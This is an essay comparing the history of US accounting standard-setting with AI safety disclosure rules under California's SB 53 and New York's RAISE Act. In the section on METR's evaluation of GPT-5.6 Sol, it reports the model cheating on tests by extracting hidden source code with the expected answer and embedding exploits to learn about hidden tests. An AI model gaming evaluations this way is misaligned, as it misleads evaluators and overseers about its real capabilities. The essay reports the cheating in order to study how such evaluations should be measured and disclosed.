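# Accounting standard-setters as a model for AI safety disclosure standards

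## What AI developers disclose about safety and why it cannot be compared

Accounting standard-setters write the rules companies follow when preparing financial statements, which report what a company owns, owes, earns and spends. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, has written these rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), since 1973. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator with legal authority over public companies' accounts, recognises them as authoritative. Most other countries use the standards of another private board, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB).

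Some policymakers and researchers have asked whether AI needs something similar. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), calls accounting an "obvious referent" for checking claims about AI. The accounting firm PwC went further in its comment to the agency and called financial reporting the gold standard, though PwC has a financial interest in that system.

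Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish safety claims, which are statements about what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. California law now requires them to publish some of these claims, and New York law will do so from January 2027. But there are no agreed criteria, meaning written rules for how a developer must measure a claim and state the result. The claims therefore lack what accountants call comparability. Even when two developers report accurately on the same hazard, a reader may be unable to tell whose model poses the greater risk.

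### System cards, safety frameworks and the law

Developers make most of their safety claims in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes how the developer tested it, what risks the developer found and what safeguards it applied. A safety framework covers all of a developer's models and sets out in advance which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Companies first published frameworks voluntarily, and California later required the largest of them to do so.

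Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards against that risk, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from internal use of their models.

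When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. Other information goes only to the state. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

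SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

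Developers judge whether a model comes near that harm against their own thresholds, which the statute describes as those "used by the large frontier developer" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute does not prescribe a test, a number of runs, a level of confidence or wording for the result. A developer must describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards, but need not adopt any particular one. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, provided that it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

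California's legislators knew that reporting was uneven, and in the findings that open the Act they called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The operative sections make reporting mandatory but do very little to standardise it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same design. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the Act closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it has the same $500 million revenue test and that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill, repeats most of the Californian duties almost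 word for word, including the clause that lets developers set their own thresholds. It requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail" and sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours.

A more important difference for comparability is that the New York bill creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could in principle use that power to prescribe a common format for safety claims, though the bill does not require it to. California's nearest equivalent is an annual review in which the Department of Technology recommends changes to how the law defines the models and developers it covers.

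SB 53 deliberately gives companies latitude. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice on the grounds that fixing rules too early may entrench bad ones, but waiting leaves the public exposed. The Act therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose evidence that later policy can build on. This is a fair argument for not writing detailed safety requirements in 2025, but a weaker one for leaving the form of the evidence open, because regulators need to compare companies' results to learn which practices work.

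### One hazard under several frameworks

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. Companies revise their frameworks regularly, so the labels and details may have changed since then.

AI developers have set different kinds of thresholds for risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework used AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI had two tiers, High and Critical, and considered marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline. Meta based its thresholds more on outcomes than on capabilities. Amazon had a single threshold for each kind of hazard.

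These scales cannot be converted into one another because the companies mostly describe their thresholds through scenarios and seldom attach a likelihood or severity. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI's High means more or less danger than a given Anthropic level. Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether even a single company's tiers for different hazards represent equal risk. They contrast this with aviation, where the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Any manufacturer's aircraft can be judged against that limit. AI developers may have good reason to avoid such numbers, because there is little data on AI catastrophes.

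Companies also differ in what triggers a full test. Anthropic began with an initial assessment and moved to a more comprehensive one where appropriate, depending partly on whether the new model was "notably more capable" than earlier ones. Microsoft looked for leading indicators of dangerous capabilities and tested in depth if it found them. Meta used comparable models to guide which evaluations it ran. The same model could therefore go through a long series of biological tests at one company and a short screening at another, even if both companies followed their frameworks.

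Developers also test their models under different conditions. Google DeepMind sought to test models with scaffolding, the surrounding software and tools that let a model carry out longer tasks, because customers will build such systems. Microsoft compared risk before and after it applied safeguards. Meta took account of how it planned to release the model. When a developer reports that a model stayed below its threshold, it may therefore have tested the model with or without tools, and with safeguards on or off. System cards could settle this by describing the test conditions in full. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information is rarely that detailed, and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

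Ziosi and colleagues compared published policies, and they acknowledge that a company may hold fuller reasoning in its internal files. That would reflect well on the company's own decisions, but it would not help outsiders compare two system cards.

### One model, three time horizons

A 2026 test that one organisation ran on a single model suggests that differences between companies are only part of the reason safety disclosures cannot be compared.

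METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures capability partly by a "50% time horizon". eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself runs.

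In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

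METR's standard method marks such attempts as failures, which gave an estimated horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose beyond 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. The choice also changes Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos.

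Part of this is a measurement problem that no rule could fix. The result depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the suspect attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its task suite.

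But the three figures come from the same attempts and differ only in how METR classified them. Each classification can be defended. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a reader who wants to know whether the model can do the work as instructed. A reader worried about a model that reaches its goal by any available route may learn more from the figure that counts exploits as successes. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both judgements, but it removes evidence mainly where there is least of it. Even with better instruments, someone would still have to decide which of these readers a published figure should serve.

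Accountants distinguish between recognition, measurement and disclosure. Recognition is deciding whether an item enters the financial statements. Measurement is choosing the number at which it appears. Disclosure is the further information, often in notes, that a reader needs to understand the figures. In Sol's case, deciding whether an exploit counts as a success resembles recognition, and turning the scored attempts into hours is measurement. METR's disclosure was good because it stated its usual rule, gave the alternatives and explained why it trusted none of them.

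The rule was METR's own, however. Another evaluator could adopt a different one, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to say in its system card which rule was used for a score. A common rule might require everyone to count cheating as failure, publish the rate of cheating and give the other estimates alongside. Readers could then have compared the 11.3-hour figure with another developer's, knowing that both companies had counted the same way, although the figure itself would still not have been robust.

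### Four separate jobs

Someone has to write a rule of that kind, and discussions of AI oversight often conflate writing it with other jobs. Accounting separates four jobs: writing the criteria, applying them, auditing against them and enforcing them. The audit provides assurance, which is an independent party's opinion, after checking, on whether a report meets the criteria.

| Job | Accounts of a US public company | Safety claims of a large developer in California |
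|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | FASB | The developer, in its safety framework |
| Applying them | The company's management | The developer, in its system card |
| Auditing against them | An independent accounting firm | Outside evaluators such as METR, by private agreement |
| Enforcing them | The SEC | The state attorney general |

According to NTIA, the American system also has a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and sets the standards for how they carry out audits. FASB sets the standards for the accounts that those firms audit.

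In AI, the developer does the first two jobs, and the third is only partly done. METR examined Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of this review, which it informally understood to be about confidential information. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither requires developers to obtain an audit.

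The lack of criteria also weakens enforcement. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The vaguer the framework, the less there is for the attorney general to enforce. The ban on misleading statements applies whatever the framework says, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If OpenAI had published only the 11.3-hour figure for Sol, it could have pointed to METR's standard method in its defence.

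More auditors alone would not fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor with enough access can already check whether a company ran the tests it reports. But to judge whether the company chose the right tests and scored them acceptably, the auditor needs criteria that the company did not write. In November 2026 a panel advising Governor Newsom recommended that California establish state standards for safety, security and transparency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators have yet to act on the recommendation.

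## How American accounting principles emerged, 1917 to 1973

American companies once chose their accounting methods about as freely as frontier AI developers now choose their tests. According to *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021), no federal agency regulated the financial reporting of publicly traded companies in the 1920s, and state laws rarely required them to give shareholders audited accounts. Managers regarded their accounts as private and worried that competitors would learn from them. *A "New Deal" for the profession* (Detzen, 2018) cites a 1927 survey in which only 892 of about 15,000 industrial companies had been audited. The New York Stock Exchange pressed its listed companies to publish more, but it could add stricter terms only when a company listed new securities.

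Companies commonly used write-ups, raising the recorded value of their land, buildings or machinery above what they had paid. Carman Blough recalls in *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* (1967) that, before he became the SEC's first chief accountant, he saw write-ups based on dubious appraisals or none at all. He adds that auditors generally accepted write-ups as management's responsibility and asked only for disclosure.

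A write-up should also increase depreciation, the annual charge that spreads the value of an asset over its working life. But auditors let companies deduct from profit only the depreciation on the original cost and take the rest from the surplus that the write-up had created.

Suppose two companies each buy machinery for $1 million, expect it to last 20 years and immediately raise its value on their books to $1.6 million. Each earns $120,000 a year before depreciation. One deducts a twentieth of the raised value, $80,000, and reports a profit of $40,000. The other deducts a twentieth of the original cost, $50,000, and reports $70,000. The second company appears 75% more profitable, although both have the same machinery and the same earnings before depreciation. To correct for the difference, an investor would need to know both the method each company used and the original cost.

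### How much companies disclosed before the law required it

Scholars have argued since the 1960s about how poor disclosure was before the federal securities laws. Zhao, Li and Xu, in *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, examined the reports of 523 companies on the New York Stock Exchange for financial years ending by December 1933. About 91% disclosed their depreciation expense, 62% their sales and 46% the cost of those sales. Only 6% published accounts without an audit. Listed companies disclosed more than most, however, and the Exchange had recently begun to require audits from companies applying to list.

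George Benston, a professor and a leading critic of the SEC, thought the case for compulsory disclosure was weak. He found that just over half of companies already disclosed their cost of goods sold in 1934. He also found little evidence of widespread fraud in company accounts before 1933, and no American case in which a court had held a public accountant criminally liable for fraud. In a 1973 study he compared companies that had disclosed their sales before the 1934 Act with those that had not. If the Act had given investors valuable new information, the second group's share returns should have changed more, but he found no such effect.

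Irwin Friend and Randolph Westerfield replied in 1975 that Benston had sorted the companies badly. All 193 companies that withheld their sales had published their net income and a balance sheet, so the test revealed little about which group disclosed better overall. Their reply weakens Benston's test but supports his point that much information was already public. In 1983 the legal historian Joel Seligman answered the claim about fraud by compiling historical evidence of fraudulent trading and manipulation. A lack of convictions is also weak evidence that there was no fraud, since investors had no mandatory standard they could use to show that accounts were misleading.

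Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the test by scoring each company on many items, including how detailed its accounts were and who had audited them, and comparing the worst tenth with the best tenth. After the 1934 Act, share-price volatility, excluding market-wide movements, fell about 10% more for the worst disclosers than for the best. The result weakens when the groups widen from tenths to fifths, and it disappears when the researchers sort companies by whether they disclosed sales, as Benston had done. They also cannot show directly that manipulation fell.

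Benston was probably right that many large listed companies disclosed a fair amount voluntarily, and the benefits of mandatory disclosure seem to have been greatest among the companies that had disclosed least. But this debate is mostly about how much companies published. Even if both companies in the depreciation example had published a depreciation figure, their profits would not have been comparable.

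### The 1917 memorandum and the Stock Exchange letters

The first national attempt at common accounting rules came from government. In 1917 Edwin Hurley, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, asked the American Institute of Accountants, which later faced a rival national body, to write them. Regulators already required railways to keep uniform accounts, and auditors did not want that requirement extended to other industries. They saw their work as a matter of professional judgement, and detailed rules might reduce it to checking compliance.

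The Institute responded with a memorandum on how to audit a balance sheet. The Federal Reserve Board published it as "Uniform Accounting", for companies seeking bank loans. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as the first guidance from any professional accounting body. Hurley had wanted criteria for the accounts themselves, but despite its title the memorandum dealt mainly with audit procedure, and companies could still choose their accounting methods. Detzen quotes a historian of the profession who suspected that the accountants had taken advantage of Hurley's confusion between accounting and auditing.

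In 1926 William Ripley, a Harvard economist, attacked company reporting in a widely read article and urged the Federal Trade Commission to act. George O. May, senior partner of the audit firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared that the government would take over accounting. He persuaded the Institute to offer the Stock Exchange its help. The Exchange declined but changed its mind after the crash of 1929, partly because one of its officials, J. M. B. Hoxsey, was troubled that companies used different methods for the same kind of transaction.

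The Institute formed a committee of senior partners from the six largest audit firms, chaired by May. In September 1932 the committee sent the Exchange a 15-page letter proposing five broad principles for all listed companies. One barred companies from reporting a profit before realising it, normally through a sale. Another required them to show loans to their own officers and affiliates separately. The Institute later added a sixth principle, and its members approved all six in 1934. These rules addressed some of the abuses of the 1920s, but the committee had chosen points on which respectable accountants already agreed. It left the choice of depreciation method, for example, to each company.

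May wanted companies to choose their own accounting methods, within wide limits. He argued in his letter that the choice was "relatively unimportant to the investor" as long as the investor knew the method and the company kept to it. He therefore proposed that each listed company make a list of its methods available to shareholders and promise to apply them consistently.

Consistency of this kind helps a reader follow one company from year to year, but it is much less useful for choosing between two companies, which was Hoxsey's concern. The Exchange never put the proposal into effect, but the letters had a lasting effect on the wording of the auditor's certificate. From 1934 the certificate stated that the accounts fairly presented the company's position "in accordance with accepted principles of accounting", although hardly anyone had written those principles down.

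### What the Securities Acts exposed

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to file a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and extended regulation to companies already listed on exchanges. It also gave the SEC power to prescribe the methods companies used in their reports, including how they valued assets and calculated depreciation.

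More than 2,500 listed companies had to register by July 1935 or lose their listing. Over 600 at first refused to publish their sales and cost of sales. The SEC let them file those figures confidentially while it held hearings, where companies described the harm they expected and analysts and bankers explained why investors needed the numbers. It then ruled against all the companies. Blough remembers the requirement to publish these figures as provoking the angriest protest.

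Anyone could now buy copies of the filings for ten cents a page. Analysts, brokers and journalists began to compare them, and for the first time outsiders could see how widely the methods of well-known companies differed. By 1937 Blough was complaining that almost every day accountants he trusted broke principles he had thought settled. May's committee had treated disclosure of methods as a substitute for uniformity, but disclosure supplied much of the evidence in favor of greater uniformity.

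The SEC dealt with asset write-ups itself. One of its first commissioners had investigated public utility holding companies and seen what inflated asset values did to them in the crash. Blough recalls that this commissioner persuaded his colleagues to take a firm stand from the first case. Detzen, however, describes a 3–2 vote in October 1934 that let the Northern States Power Company keep its written-up accounts if it added a footnote showing the alternative results. The SEC soon settled on cost as the ceiling for asset values, and Blough, writing in 1967, knew of only two exceptions. Because it had legal power, the SEC could remove a permitted accounting alternative, at least when its commissioners agreed.

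The SEC's commissioners disagreed about the rest of accounting. Two wanted the SEC to write a full set of principles, while others opposed this or were unconvinced. In April 1938 the SEC compromised, announcing that it would presume accounts misleading if their principles lacked "substantial authoritative support". This gave the accounting profession an opportunity to provide that support.

### The Committee on Accounting Procedure, 1939 to 1959

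The large audit firms responded because they expected the SEC to write the rules if they did not. They agreed to contribute equally to a fund, and in late 1938 the Institute turned a small committee into the Committee on Accounting Procedure, with 21 members by Blough's count. The Committee could issue pronouncements without a vote of the Institute's members or approval from its governing council, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged*.

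At its first meeting the Committee considered writing a comprehensive statement of principles. Members thought this might take five years and doubted that the SEC would wait. They decided instead to deal with the most pressing controversies one at a time, or in their words to "put out the brush fires before they created a conflagration". This was sensible at the time, but it meant that the Committee settled each question without first agreeing on what profit was or whom financial statements were for. When it tried again to write a general statement in 1949, the results satisfied nobody. It abandoned the attempt and in 1953 issued a revised collection of its earlier bulletins.

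The Committee also tolerated alternatives. It planned from the start to recommend "one or more alternative procedures" on a topic where it could, and to reject others. Companies could depart from its bulletins but had to justify doing so. Every bulletin needed a two-thirds majority, and Blough reports that members sometimes reached it through compromise and equivocal wording. At other times they avoided condemning a well-established practice because they feared companies would reject the whole bulletin.

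Few members could give the work their full attention. Even the first research director, a professor, spent only half his time on it. Most members also belonged to audit firms, whose income came from the companies that would have to follow the bulletins. James Landis, then the SEC's chairman, had complained in 1936 that some leading accountants seemed more loyal to management than to investors. A member who supported a rule his firm's clients disliked would have to defend it to them, though none of this proves that members voted for their clients' interests.

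The Committee still narrowed the range of accounting practices, and Blough argues that companies usually adopted a position almost at once when the Committee stated it clearly. He is not a neutral source, since he sat on the Committee and later served as the Institute's director of research. But his account suggests that the profession could make companies follow a rule when its members agreed on one.

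### The Accounting Principles Board and the investment credit

By 1957 critics wanted a comprehensive statement of principles and a role for people outside the Institute. The Institute's new president called for a review, and in 1959 the Accounting Principles Board replaced the Committee. At least three of the Board's members were presidents or financial vice-presidents of companies, and three were professors. The Institute, by then renamed the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), created a research department so that the Board's opinions could be based on systematic study.

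The research soon produced two studies, published in 1961 and 1962, which set out basic postulates of accounting and derived broad principles from them. The Board declined to adopt the studies in April 1962 because they departed too far from existing practice. It still had no agreed theory when it had to decide a hard question eight months later.

Congress had introduced a tax credit in 1962 for companies that bought new equipment, worth up to 7% of the price. Suppose a company buys a $1 million machine that will last ten years, and would otherwise report an after-tax profit of $500,000 a year. The credit reduces its tax bill by $70,000. The company could add the whole amount to its profit in the first year or spread it over the machine's life. The figures below ignore the credit's effect on later tax deductions.

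| Treatment of the $70,000 credit | Reported profit, year 1 | Reported profit, each of years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | $570,000 | $500,000 |
| Spread over ten years | $507,000 | $507,000 |

Those who favoured spreading the credit argued that a company earns profit by using a machine, not by buying it, and that the credit made the machine cheaper. Their opponents saw the credit as a reduction in tax for the year the company received it, and thought that year's accounts should show it. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them requires a view of what profit should measure. More data would not have settled the question, because nobody disputed the amount of the credit or when the company received it.

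In December 1962 the Board required companies to spread the credit. Several of the largest audit firms made clear that they would not insist on this with their clients. In January 1963 the SEC announced that it would accept either treatment. In March 1964 the Board gave way and allowed both, though it still called spreading the better method. Two companies with the same machine, earnings and tax bill could again report different profits.

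The Board tried to reopen the question in 1967 and again in 1971, and Zeff counts the 1971 attempt as its third defeat on the subject. That year Congress passed a law that no company had to use a particular method for the credit in its published accounts.

All the Board's weaknesses contributed to this failure. Its members came from firms that disagreed with one another and could ignore its decisions, and it had just turned down the only general theory available. It also had no authority once the SEC withheld support. Charles Horngren, an accounting professor who served on the Board for five years, compared it to lower management under the SEC, doing an enormous amount of work for no salary. He thought critics were unfair to call the Board timid when it could never count on the SEC to back it. John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant at the time, rejected the comparison and called the relationship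 a partnership. Zeff suspects that Burton may have been thinking of the Board's successor.

The Board made some changes, including a 1971 opinion that brought present value, the worth today of money due later, into GAAP. But a bitter dispute over how to account for company mergers ended in 1970 with two contested opinions, and pressure grew on the AICPA to replace the Board.

### The Wheat report and the founding of FASB

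In 1971 the AICPA appointed a study group under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner. The group recommended in 1972 that standard-setting remain private but move out of the AICPA. A new foundation would raise the money and appoint a board of seven salaried, full-time members, who would cut their ties to their firms or employers. The AICPA accepted the plan that year, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board replaced the Accounting Principles Board in 1973.

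These changes addressed the members' divided loyalties and lack of time more directly than the Board's other problems. The theory was still missing, and a separate AICPA study group was working on the objectives of financial statements. The SEC kept its power to overrule the new board. Full-time members would not have protected the Board from Congress in 1971 either. Zeff finds that from the 1990s companies and banks increasingly asked members of Congress to make FASB back down.

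AI safety disclosure today has some of the conditions that accounting had in 1935. California's law requires large developers to publish their own approach and follow it, much as May proposed in 1932, and outsiders can see how far the developers' methods differ. The most important missing condition is a regulator with the SEC's power to prescribe methods and reject reports. The new office in New York may come closest, but its powers over reporting are untested. AI also lacks an organised profession, separate from the developers, whose members must sign off on what developers publish. AI evaluators have no common unit for danger, whereas accountants in 1935 shared double-entry bookkeeping and measured everything in dollars, even when they disagreed about profit.

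## How the SEC delegates standard-setting to a private board

FASB has no legal power over any company. Public companies in the United States follow its standards because the SEC, which does have that power, has chosen to treat them as authoritative. The SEC and Congress built this arrangement in stages between 1938 and 2003.

### From the SEC's power to FASB's standards

The legal basis for the delegation starts with section 19 of the Securities Act of 1933. The section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 77S*, lets the SEC prescribe the form of a company's accounts, the items in its balance sheet and the methods it uses to prepare them. A company that follows an SEC rule in good faith is not liable under the Act for doing so, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

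The SEC has mostly let others set accounting standards. Blough argued in the 1930s that it had neither the time nor the resources to develop them, according to the SEC Historical Society. Burton later made a similar point about money and staff, and also thought the SEC would be more effective overseeing standards than writing them. The Society adds that the arrangement had a side benefit for the SEC, because somebody else took the first criticism when a standard proved unpopular.

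The phrase "substantial authoritative support" comes from Accounting Series Release 4, the SEC's compromise of April 1938. A company whose accounting methods lacked such support could no longer make its accounts acceptable by adding a footnote, as Northern States Power had done in 1934. But the release did not specify whose support counted, and two incompatible methods could both have respectable backers, as happened with the investment credit.

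Release 150, the SEC's *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (December 1973), largely closed this gap. It restated the SEC's own authority over accounting but recognised the profession's expertise, energy and resources. The SEC would treat FASB's pronouncements as having substantial authoritative support, and practices that contradicted them as having none, unless it decided otherwise. A company could no longer defend a method that FASB had ruled out by finding a large audit firm that approved of it.

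For almost 30 years FASB's status rested on this policy. Then accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 108 of the Act allows the SEC to recognise a private body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" under securities law if the body meets certain criteria.

### The Section 108 criteria

The statute does not give a reason for each criterion. The right-hand column below infers one, partly from the failures of FASB's predecessors.

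| What Section 108 requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The body is a private entity | Officials writing the standards directly and rewriting them after each election |
| Its trustees serve the public interest, and most have had no association with a registered audit firm for at least two years | Control by audit firms, whose clients must follow the standards |
| Its money comes from the fee described in Section 109 | Donors who could stop paying because they dislike a standard |
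| Its procedures ensure prompt consideration of necessary changes, by majority vote | Long delays, and a minority that can block a rule |
| It considers how to keep standards current, and how far international convergence is necessary or appropriate | Standards that fail to cover new kinds of transaction, and needless differences between countries |
| The SEC determines that it can improve financial reporting and protect investors | A body that meets the formal conditions but does poor work |

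The body must also give the SEC and the public an annual report with its own audited accounts, which makes it harder to hide where its money comes from.

Majority voting removes the two-thirds requirement that had caused problems for the Committee on Accounting Procedure. The condition on trustees is weaker than it looks, because it covers the people who appoint the board rather than the board's members, and it limits trustees from audit firms but not from the companies that prepare accounts. A foundation whose trustees were mostly corporate finance directors could pass the numerical test, though the SEC might still find that they did not serve the public interest.

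FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, asked for recognition about two weeks after the Act became law. The SEC granted it on April 25, 2003, in its *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003). FASB's members generally served five-year terms, which the Foundation could renew once.

One of the Act's criteria for recognition was Section 109 funding, but FASB could not collect the fee until the SEC had recognised it. The SEC therefore recognised FASB on the expectation that it would then receive the funding. It also issued its decision as a policy statement, which did not require public comment. Huber (2015), in *The SEC's Ultra Vires Recognition of the FASB*, argues that the SEC exceeded its legal powers in recognising the board. The SEC's approach to the funding criterion was practical, but a better-drafted statute would have allowed provisional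 recognition.

The Act leaves the SEC with alternatives if FASB performs badly. Section 108 preserves the SEC's authority to establish accounting principles itself, and the SEC pointed out in 2003 that the Act does not limit how many private bodies the SEC may recognise. Recognising a second body could be awkward, however, because if its rules for a transaction differed from FASB's, companies would regain the choice of methods that Release 150 had narrowed.

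A private body can also write standards without official recognition. The Congressional Research Service's *Accounting and Auditing Regulatory Structure* (2017) cites the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which had issued provisional standards although neither Congress nor the SEC recognised it as an official standard-setter. Companies could choose whether to use them. Private criteria for AI safety claims would also start out voluntary unless a legislature or regulator gave them legal force.

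### Who pays for FASB

Before 2003 the Financial Accounting Foundation relied on sales of publications and voluntary contributions from audit firms and companies. The organizations that had to apply FASB's standards were therefore helping to fund them, and any donor could stop contributing.

In 1976 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee charged in a study called *The Accounting Establishment* that the large audit firms had too much influence over the board. The Financial Accounting Foundation (1977) replied that less than two of the study's 1,760 pages covered FASB's standard-setting, and that the study mentioned only four of its standards. One of those four, on research and development costs, had eliminated the practices the study criticized. The Foundation was defending itself, but its example shows that a board with donors could still take accounting choices away from companies. It does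 not show that donations never affected which subjects the board took up or how quickly it moved.

Section 109 replaced the contributions with a compulsory annual accounting support fee. The text in GovInfo's *§ 7218. Accounting standards* divides the fee among companies with publicly traded securities according to their size on the stock market:

company's payment = total fee × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all paying companies)

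Both averages cover the 12 months before the budget year. If the total fee is $30 million, a company that accounts for 1% of the combined market value pays $300,000, even if it opposes FASB's latest standard. The Act allows different treatment for different classes of company, so the exact amount may vary.

The total fee cannot exceed FASB's recoverable budget expenses. FASB may also earn money from other sources, such as publications, if the SEC judges that they do not endanger the board's actual or perceived independence. When the SEC reviewed the first fee in its 2003 order, *FASB Accounting Support Fee*, the Foundation told the commissioners that it would no longer accept contributions from the accounting profession.

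The SEC reviews the fee every year. The Foundation's trustees approved FASB's 2025 budget on November 19, 2024, and sent it to the SEC three days later. The commissioners examined it alongside the budgets of the Foundation and its other board, which writes standards for state and local governments. In its *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025), dated January 17, the SEC found the fee consistent with Section 109.

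According to CFO Dive (2026), 8,706 companies paid the fee in 2024. Total fees for 2026 fell 11%, from $32.8 million to about $29 million. FASB's budgeted expenses fell only slightly, to $55.3 million, so the fee covers a little over half of them.

Congress tried to keep the fee out of federal budget politics. Under the Act, the fee is not public money, and FASB does not need an appropriation, the annual vote by which Congress funds government agencies. This protection is incomplete because, according to the 2025 order, the White House budget office considers FASB's spending of the fee subject to sequestration, the automatic cuts that Congress introduced to control federal spending.

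### How the SEC influences FASB without overruling it

The SEC can refuse to accept a FASB standard, as it did in 1978 with the board's rules for oil and gas companies. In 2003, it described such refusals as rare. It also has other ways to influence accounting, most of which it can use long before FASB votes.

The Foundation chooses FASB's members, but the SEC expects advance notice of each appointment and wants the Foundation to consider its views. This practice predates Sarbanes-Oxley. In 1996 the Foundation changed the makeup of its own board and appointed three new trustees, in consultation with the SEC's chairman, to give more weight to people without a special interest in the standards.

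If the SEC's staff find a problem that may require a new standard, an amendment or an interpretation, they can refer it to FASB or to its Emerging Issues Task Force, a part-time committee that deals with unclear cases. The SEC expects a timely answer. If FASB declines to take up the problem or cannot resolve it soon enough, it must say so promptly, suggest a solution and work with the SEC's staff to protect investors in the meantime. An SEC observer attends the Task Force's meetings and can speak but not vote, so members usually know the staff's position before they decide.

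Staff have more direct influence when they review companies' filings. They can question a company's accounting and press the company to change it, even where FASB has not yet addressed the issue. They also publish Staff Accounting Bulletins, which explain the positions they will take in these reviews. The bulletins are not SEC rules, but companies have good reason to follow them. In 2022, staff issued a bulletin telling companies that safeguarded customers' crypto-assets to record a liability for them. Staff withdrew it in January 2025, shortly after the administration changed. Staff can change practice quickly through bulletins, but later officials can reverse them just as quickly.

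The annual fee review gives the SEC some influence over FASB's funding, but less than it has over the funding of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC must approve that board's budget, whereas FASB approves its own.

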